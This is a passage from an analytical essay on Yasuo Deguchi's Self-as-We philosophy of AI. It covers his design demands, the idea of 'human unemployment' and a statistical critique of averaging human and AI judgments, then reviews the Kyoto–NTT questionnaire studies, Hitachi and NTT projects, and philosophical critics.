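Deguchi asks for restraint, but in the ministry slides he also wants designers to build "existential value" into AI, as they already build in efficiency, environmental protection and well-being. He pictures everything that exists as cargo on a conveyor belt that moves towards an unavoidable end. A stone's belt runs from when it forms out of the cooling mantle to when the mantle melts it again. A human being's belt runs from birth to death, and people act out stories about their lives along the way.

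Many journeys stop early, often by chance. Deguchi therefore locates existential value in the resolve to see the journey through, which a small child who dies of an illness can show as fully as someone who dies at ninety. He derives three demands from it:

- AI should help people act consistently over very long periods. His counterexample is the short videos on social media, which encourage short-sighted behaviour.
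- It should make people more resilient after failure. An AI that leads a user to suicide after a setback is the extreme violation.
- It should send people back to the other members of their WE. An AI that shuts a user up in conversation with itself fails this demand, while one that answers a question by suggesting whom to ask in person meets it.

The last demand is the most distinctive. It is also the most awkward commercially, because a company that earns money from attention would have to build a product that sends its customers elsewhere. The demand also makes the ban on induced dependence more concrete, since a designer can check how often a system refers users to other people.

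Long-term consistency needs more care because, as Deguchi says, people swing between conflicting life stories, such as comfort and long life, devotion to a mission, or a defiant refusal of both. A system that held a woman of forty to the plan she made at twenty would be consistent but oppressive. Deguchi can answer that the plan may change as long as the resolve to see life through stays constant. A designer would find that resolve much harder to measure than progress towards a plan.

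In practice, these demands are mostly about what AI should do for people, and the fellowship model gives the AI very little in return. TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* quotes Suleyman asking for AI that "always prioritizes human well-being", and a Microsoft engineer could accept all three demands as ways to meet that goal.

### Human unemployment

Suleyman also promises that AI will serve people without replacing them. Deguchi doubts that good intentions will be enough. If people have valued themselves as the most intelligent beings on earth, he argues, an AI that surpasses them takes away their self-esteem, their sense of being irreplaceable and their reason for existing. He calls this "human unemployment", and it goes beyond the mass loss of intellectual jobs, which he also thinks might happen. The term goes back at least to his 2023 book, and the Kyoto research project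 Smart WE listed it among the book's themes when announcing it.

He blames a tradition he calls "capabilism", traced to Aristotle, that bases human worth on what people can do. His first answer is to reject this tradition and argue that an "I" matters because its incapability makes it part of a WE, which could not exist without that "I". Everyone is therefore irreplaceable in all circumstances, however clever machines become. Deguchi calls the result a self-esteem that is immune to the singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. He adds that cars and aeroplanes have long been faster than people, and this has not hurt anyone's pride.

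This is partly right, since few people think that a newborn or a man with dementia has less worth because a computer reasons better. But Deguchi makes people irreplaceable only by definition. A translator who has lost her clients to AI remains indispensable to every WE that she belongs to as its "I", including the one that makes her breakfast, but she wanted to be indispensable to her clients. Air is also necessary for her breakfast, so being necessary can hardly be what gives her worth. Deguchi also assumes what he needs to show when he makes the comparison with cars. Few people ever thought that running fast was the point of being human, but by his own account a long tradition has held that intelligence is.

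### Do human and AI errors cancel out?

Deguchi's second answer, which he takes from the science of measurement, keeps a role for the human intellect. From the nineteenth century on, physicists measured quantities such as the speed of light by both optical and electromagnetic methods, and the results differed by more than chance could explain. They concluded that every method has a hidden bias, or systematic error, that nobody can detect using that method alone. They treated these biases as if they were random errors scattered evenly around the true value, so averaging the results of many methods would cancel much of the bias.

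Deguchi extends this to all knowledge. People may be too attached to their own perspective, and he suspects that current AI averages things too much. If people gave up inquiry, AI's bias would skew its conclusions and nobody would notice. In the ministry slides, he recommends that people and AI work somewhat independently, compare their results and settle on something in between. People only have to be different from AI, not better at anything, so he concludes that human unemployment will not happen.

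Following the advice to meet in the middle can give a worse estimate than using the AI alone. Suppose, in an example that is not Deguchi's, that a person and an AI estimate the same quantity. Their errors are unbiased and independent, with a standard deviation of 10 for the person and 1 for the AI. The plain average of their estimates has a standard deviation of √(10² + 1²)/2, or about 5, which is five times the AI's.

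A weighted average does better. Let h and a be the two standard deviations and r the correlation between the errors. The best weight for the human estimate is

w = (a² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha).

If the human's and the AI's errors are independent, the human's answer gets a weight of about 1%, which reduces the AI's error only from 1 to 0.995. Some correlation is likely in practice, because language models learn from human writing. The human's weight falls to zero at a correlation of 0.1. Above 0.1 it turns negative, which moves the best estimate slightly away from the human's answer. The person would still be providing information, but this is unlikely to restore anyone's self-esteem.

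The example assumes that neither side is biased, but bias is Deguchi's main concern. He also revised the argument in slides for an April 2026 talk at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, where he says that averaging cannot serve as a simple, general remedy and that people and AI must examine their differences case by case. The calculation is therefore mainly an objection to the earlier version of his argument.

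The revised argument still holds with different numbers. If the AI's answers are now 3 too high on average, while the person's remain unbiased but just as erratic as before, running the AI again will never reveal the problem. Over a hundred questions, however, the average gap between the AI's answers and the person's would be about 3, with a standard error of about 1, which is enough to make an investigator suspicious. The investigator can therefore use a poor estimator to detect bias in a good one, even when the two sets of answers shouldn't be averaged.

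But the gap doesn't show whose bias it is. Deguchi concedes in the April slides that comparison reveals only a composite of human and AI bias. An AI that is 3 too high and a person who is 2 too low produce a gap of 5, and so do many other combinations. If both are 3 too high, there is no gap. Finding the source of the bias requires something more, such as an experiment or another kind of observer.

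People can expose AI's bias only as long as their own judgments are somewhat accurate, so ability matters more than Deguchi allows. Being different from AI is not enough. A broken thermometer that displays random numbers differs from every working one, but it is a poor way to check them.

In the same April slides, he says that AI already surpasses the human brain at processing online information and producing text and images. He calls AI a "probability machine", meaning that its individual outputs are uncertain but their long-run frequencies are fixed in advance, and says the brain is not one. He thinks that neither better performance nor sensors that read the physical world directly would free AI from bias. The question mark he puts after "excessive averaging" is fair, because he offers no measurements of it.

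He also thinks AI should not become too much like us, because it would then inherit the human biases that it could otherwise help reveal. He therefore wants to drop what he calls Turing's definition of AI, a computer that people cannot tell from a human. Suleyman, by contrast, lists the Turing Test among the great milestones that AI has passed. Deguchi's demand is hard to reconcile with his hope for an e-person that fears death and struggles with temptation as people do, because this friend would need a human character but a nonhuman way of knowing.

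It is less clear why the other observer has to be human. Deguchi warns that if people leave the cancelling of biases to AI, AI bias will get into that process too. This warning treats AI as a single observer with a single bias. Yet in his own example of a successful correction, humans corrected other humans. Evolutionary biologists long neglected the role of females in choosing mates, until women and others with a different viewpoint entered the field. Two AIs with different designs, training data and sensors could expose each other's biases in the same way, and the measurement principle is to use as many different methods as possible.

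AIs could not expose a bias that they all share. Today's language models learn from much of the same material by similar methods, so people still have a role as outsiders. How long that lasts depends on how varied AI systems become and how well people can follow their work, neither of which can be determined from Deguchi's principle. Even if the role is permanent, a few thousand well-chosen people might fill it, which would leave almost everyone else relying on Deguchi's first answer.

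## Who has taken up the idea, and what have studies and critics found?

Deguchi argues that people keep their worth even when machines are cleverer than they are, because they belong to a "we". This philosophical claim is open to dispute, but researchers can study whether feeling part of a "we" benefits people. Most of the studies so far come from a partnership between Kyoto University and NTT, Japan's largest telecommunications company.

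Kyoto University and NTT began their partnership in November 2019. NTT wanted a philosophy to guide IOWN, the optical communications network it was developing. The pandemic then gave them a more urgent subject. In *With コロナ時代の個人と社会の在り方を捉える性格特性尺度を創出*, they described people who felt lonely or cut off while working and studying from home, and others whose loyalty to their own group had turned into hostility towards outsiders. The partners created a questionnaire, the Self-as-We scale, to find out who was at risk and why.

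### What the scale measures

In *「われわれとしての自己」を評価する*, Watanabe, Murata and colleagues (2020) explain how they built the scale. Deguchi, one of the authors, worked with NTT researchers to break his theory down into eleven concepts, such as oneness with the group and the absence of a centre. They wrote two statements for each. For 14 of the 22 statements, respondents imagine working towards a goal in a team of five to ten people. They rate on a seven-point scale how far they agree with statements such as that they take the team's success as their own, or that a team can hold together without a leader. The other eight statements cover broader ideas, such as feeling part of the same world as the nature around them.

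The researchers recruited 559 people online and analysed the answers of 516, excluding those who gave the same answer throughout. They had expected the team statements to reflect seven concepts, but the answers fell into only two clusters. "We-orientation" is mostly about caring how the team does. "I-orientation", despite its name, includes being comfortable without a leader and feeling both active and passive in a group. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to related statements go together, was 0.84 for the first cluster and 0.70 for the second, out of a maximum of 1. The broader statements formed a single measure with an alpha of 0.83.

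People can score highly on this scale without accepting Deguchi's theory. For example, a footballer who believes the self is a lone "I" can still be delighted when the team wins. None of the scale's 22 statements mentions tools, machines or AI, although the theory counts all three as members of the "we".

The scale could not test the theory's central claim in any case. *共同行為の場を評価する Self-as-We尺度の開発*, a later paper by Toda, Yokoyama and colleagues, presents Deguchi's distinction between an external Self-as-We, which exists whether or not anyone notices it, and an internal one, in which the "I" sees itself as entrusted with part of an action. The scale measures only the internal kind, so even if everyone in Japan got the lowest possible score, Deguchi could still maintain that riding a bicycle is the action of a WE.

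### Low spirits, group talks and office rank

In *新型コロナウイルス感染拡大下における抑うつ傾向と「われわれとしての自己」との関係*, Murata, Watanabe and Deguchi (2020) asked the same 559 people in June 2020 how they had felt during that spring's state of emergency. About 46% scored 16 or higher on a standard 0–60 depression questionnaire, where 16 is a common threshold for suspecting depression.

Among the 364 people who regularly took part in team activities, each extra point of we-orientation was associated with a depression score 1.74 points lower (about a sixth of a standard deviation), after the researchers allowed for age, sex, marital status and perceived social standing. The other two measures showed no clear link with depression in this group, and none of the three did among the 195 people who had no team activities. The one clear association had a p-value of 0.019, which is weak evidence when it is the lowest p-value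 from six tests. The researchers warn that depression may instead lower we-orientation, since depressed people often withdraw from others.

In a second study, *「われわれとしての自己観」とコミュニケーション* (2022), Nakatani, Murata and colleagues had 40 women meet online in groups of four. The women first filled in the Self-as-We scale. Each group then had 40 minutes to swap travel stories, think up ideas for a holiday aimed at women, and write a proposal. Women with higher we-orientation were more satisfied afterwards (r = 0.39), more willing to take part again (r = 0.52) and more inclined to recommend the experience to a friend (r = 0.49).

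A correlation of 0.39 means that we-orientation accounts for about 15% of the variation in satisfaction. These figures come from only 36 women, and their answers are not independent because women in the same group were reacting to the same conversation. The paper also reports nearly 200 correlations, about ten of which would look significant by chance alone. Cheerful people may rate both themselves and their evenings more highly, but this can't fully explain the result, because the women with higher we-orientation also found the final task harder (0.48). The researchers don't report whether these women's groups wrote better proposals.

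In the largest study, NTT surveyed about 150,000 employees across its group in December 2022, using a shorter version of the scale on which people rate their workplace rather than themselves. Toda and colleagues had tested its seven statements on 1,845 employees of various companies. The answers were very consistent, with an alpha of at least 0.93 for both small and large groups, but at NTT the alpha was only 0.76.

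*働く場に対するSelf-as-We評価と従業員の属性の関係*, by Tsuchiya, Akahori and colleagues, analysed 81,622 of the responses. Average scores rose with rank, from 3.65 out of 5 for ordinary staff to 3.83 for managers and 3.99 for executives and heads of organisations. A randomly chosen executive is 39 percentage points more likely to outscore a randomly chosen ordinary employee than to be outscored by one. But rank accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores, because there are few executives and people of the same rank differ widely.

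The researchers suggest that senior staff need to see the team as a whole, and that people who already see it that way may be more likely to be promoted. Alternatively, decisions may feel shared mainly to the people who make them. A department head can sincerely report that everyone's opinion counts while the staff below disagree. If so, the people nearest the centre of a WE are poor judges of whether that centre is empty, and a company that wants to know should ask its most junior employees.

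None of these studies changed how people saw themselves and then observed the effects, so none can show that adopting Self-as-We makes people happier or better colleagues. Researchers could teach the idea to a randomly chosen half of a company's teams and compare them with the rest some months later. The studies don't test any claim about AI either. For that, researchers would need people to work with the same AI system, serving as a tool in one group and as a fellow in another.

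### A machine that argues back

A publicly funded project called Smart WE has come closest to planning such a test. It runs from the 2022 financial year to March 2028, on a budget of ¥88.2 million before overheads. In his interim report to the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, Deguchi argues that smart technology is weakening relationships offline and breeding mobs online. He partly blames a Western ideal of the self-sufficient individual, which he thinks this technology reinforces. The project starts from this diagnosis, and the interim results do not test it.

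The project's working hypothesis is that an e-person that shares risks with people will do more to revive their relationships than one that merely serves them. The team planned to try out e-persons as facilitators in the city of Echizen and the suburbs along the Odakyu railway near Tokyo.

The first trial, at two Echizen high schools in the summer of 2023, used an online tool for reaching agreement but no e-person. Pupils had trouble accessing the tool, and there was too little discussion. Deguchi's report calls the experiment a failure, and the team turned to a simpler one with the local junior chamber, an association of young business people. In January 2024, researchers measured how far people around a station café on the Odakyu line felt part of a "we", before installing a digital message board there. They planned the main experiment for the end of that year, followed by trials with an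 e-person.

The report also mentions a robot arm that could serve as a facilitator. The arm would be far from the e-person of Deguchi's philosophy, which struggles with temptation and fears death. If it got strangers talking, that would show it was a good facilitator, but a servant can be one too. To test the hypothesis, the team would have to compare two equally capable machines, only one of which had something to lose, and it is not obvious how to arrange that with a robot arm.

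Nine of the project's researchers work for the engineering company Hitachi, which has run a laboratory with Kyoto University since 2016. At the laboratory's January 2024 symposium, which more than 600 people attended, laboratory researcher Tadayuki Matsumura complained that chatbots avoid risk by never putting an opinion of their own to users. He wants to develop the e-person into something like a close friend or rival who argues back. According to *人とAIの＜WE＞社会* (2024), an account of the symposium in Hitachi's technical journal 日立評論, the laboratory is already working on tools to help communities reach decisions. One, an "AI facilitator", holds virtual meetings between simulated participants to work out what the real ones are thinking.

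An AI that disagrees openly fits the fellowship model well, but the simulated meetings fit it less well. A facilitator that has rehearsed everyone's reactions may be able to predict where each participant will concede, while the participants have no comparable knowledge of the facilitator. Deguchi's ban on controlling the "I" seems to require at least that participants know about the rehearsal and can see its predictions about them.

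Hitachi's chief technology officer closed the symposium by observing that the speakers had preferred coexistence to domination by either side, but he cautioned that values differ between countries and regions.

### From philosophy to company policy

NTT made Self-as-We the basis of its group's sustainability charter, adopted in November 2021, and also uses the idea in its research on well-being. NTT's *What is Social Well-being?* explains Self-as-We with the example of a football team. Under a stern coach, the team looks united but the players are unhappy, and if everyone trains as they please, there is no teamwork. NTT recommends something in between, where players set their own goals, propose training routines and ask the coach for advice.

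This is sensible management advice, but it keeps little of Deguchi's theory. NTT sums up Self-as-We as caring about other people's happiness as well as one's own, which most believers in the individual "I" would endorse. In Deguchi's theory, the ball and the pitch play the match along with the footballers, but the example leaves them out. The milder version is easier for a company to adopt because it includes no obligations to machines, such as keeping an old server that still works.

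Another NTT project, "Another Me", raises harder questions. It is a digital double meant to act in society on a person's behalf. At the laboratory's March 2025 symposium, an NTT researcher said the double must be recognisable as that person, act without instructions, and do things that the person regards as their own. His team and Kyoto philosophers distinguished a "functional I", a bundle of characteristics that a machine might copy, from an "indexical I", the one who is here now doing something. The distinction is useful, but it also exposes a problem. Deguchi says the "I" always takes part in the final stage of a decision, but if the double accepts a job offer while its owner is asleep, the owner is absent from that stage.

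Deguchi gave a keynote at the same event about the Kyoto Institute of Philosophy, which he helps run and which funded his 2025 paper. Hitachi's account of the symposium, *新たな価値の社会実装* (2025), reports his view that the twentieth century was about technology and economics and the twenty-first will be about values. For him, a value is what gives a person's scattered actions a direction and holds them together. The institute wants a society with many layers of value, where conflicting values coexist without blending into a compromise. He thinks philosophy's job is to add options, and he presents Self-as-We as one of them.

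This modesty makes the idea easier to offer to companies whose customers hold many different views, but it is in some tension with Deguchi's ethics. If Self-as-We is one option among many, the master–slave model is presumably another, and Deguchi thinks that model is wrong. He can welcome many values and still reject some, but he then needs to say which disagreements a layered society should live with and which it should settle.

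### Critics and neighbours

Until 2025 Deguchi published almost entirely in Japanese and presented his ideas abroad mainly in talks. Kyoto University's list of his work for 2022 includes an online lecture for Mahidol University in Thailand, a paper on the WE-turn in Japanese Buddhism for an international congress, and talks on logic and on Dōgen in the United States. The special issue of *Open Philosophy* then gave critics a full statement of his ideas in English to respond to.

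One contributor restates the theory as "conditionalism", the view that an action is a whole made up of all its necessary and jointly sufficient conditions. The contributor argues that this also removes the supposed gap between mind and body, since mental and physical conditions are parts of one whole. This supports Deguchi's attack on the isolated "I". But the term "conditionalism" also suits opponents who regard the road and the air as mere conditions of the ride, since nobody owes moral concern to a condition as such.

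Another contributor doubts that a logical argument will persuade people in the West to give up the autonomous "I", because they have absorbed it through long cultural training. This is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to change a workplace with a charter, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. Deguchi himself calls part of the "I" a natural illusion, and such an illusion would probably persist even after it was refuted.

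Other relational views with Asian roots lead to different conclusions about machines. Mercedes Valmisa, who works on early Chinese philosophy, does not require every system that acts to include a human. On such a view, a group of AI programs trading with one another could be a system that acts, whereas Deguchi would call it a THEY unless one of the programs was conscious.

According to the Confucian role ethics developed by the American philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, people are made by their roles, such as parent, child, teacher or friend. Applied to a robot in a nursing home, this view would give more definite guidance than membership of a WE, since the floor is a member too. The robot would owe residents what a carer owes them. Deguchi could object that "servant" is also a role, and that role ethics needs a further principle to rule it out.

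The sharpest criticism in the special issue comes from a Daoist response. It starts from a self that is always in the making, which it calls "i-ing", and treats AI and animals as an "allocated i". It objects to the moral demands that a "totalitarian" WE places on its members. Instead of moralising technology, it recommends "daoing" it, so that technology evolves together with people, animals and the environment.

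Deguchi's reply is that he designed the empty-centred WE as the opposite of a dictatorship, and that it cannot exist without the "I", which keeps a permanent final say. The Self-as-We scale also includes a statement that a team may have members who don't actively take part. Being indispensable gives the "I" only weak protection, since a prisoner forced to dig a ditch is also indispensable to the digging, but having the final say protects it better.

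This answers the fear of a tyrant but not the complaint about moral demands. In Deguchi's later work, a WE has a duty to improve itself, which every member inherits. Even without a ruler, a community can make life miserable for someone who doesn't want to be improved. Deguchi could reply that a WE improves by becoming less oppressive, so pressing people too hard would be self-defeating. He would then have to accept limits on what members may demand of one another, even for the good of the WE. The Daoist alternative has the opposite problem. If people stop making moral demands of technology, it is unclear on what grounds they could refuse a surveillance system that had evolved comfortably alongside them.
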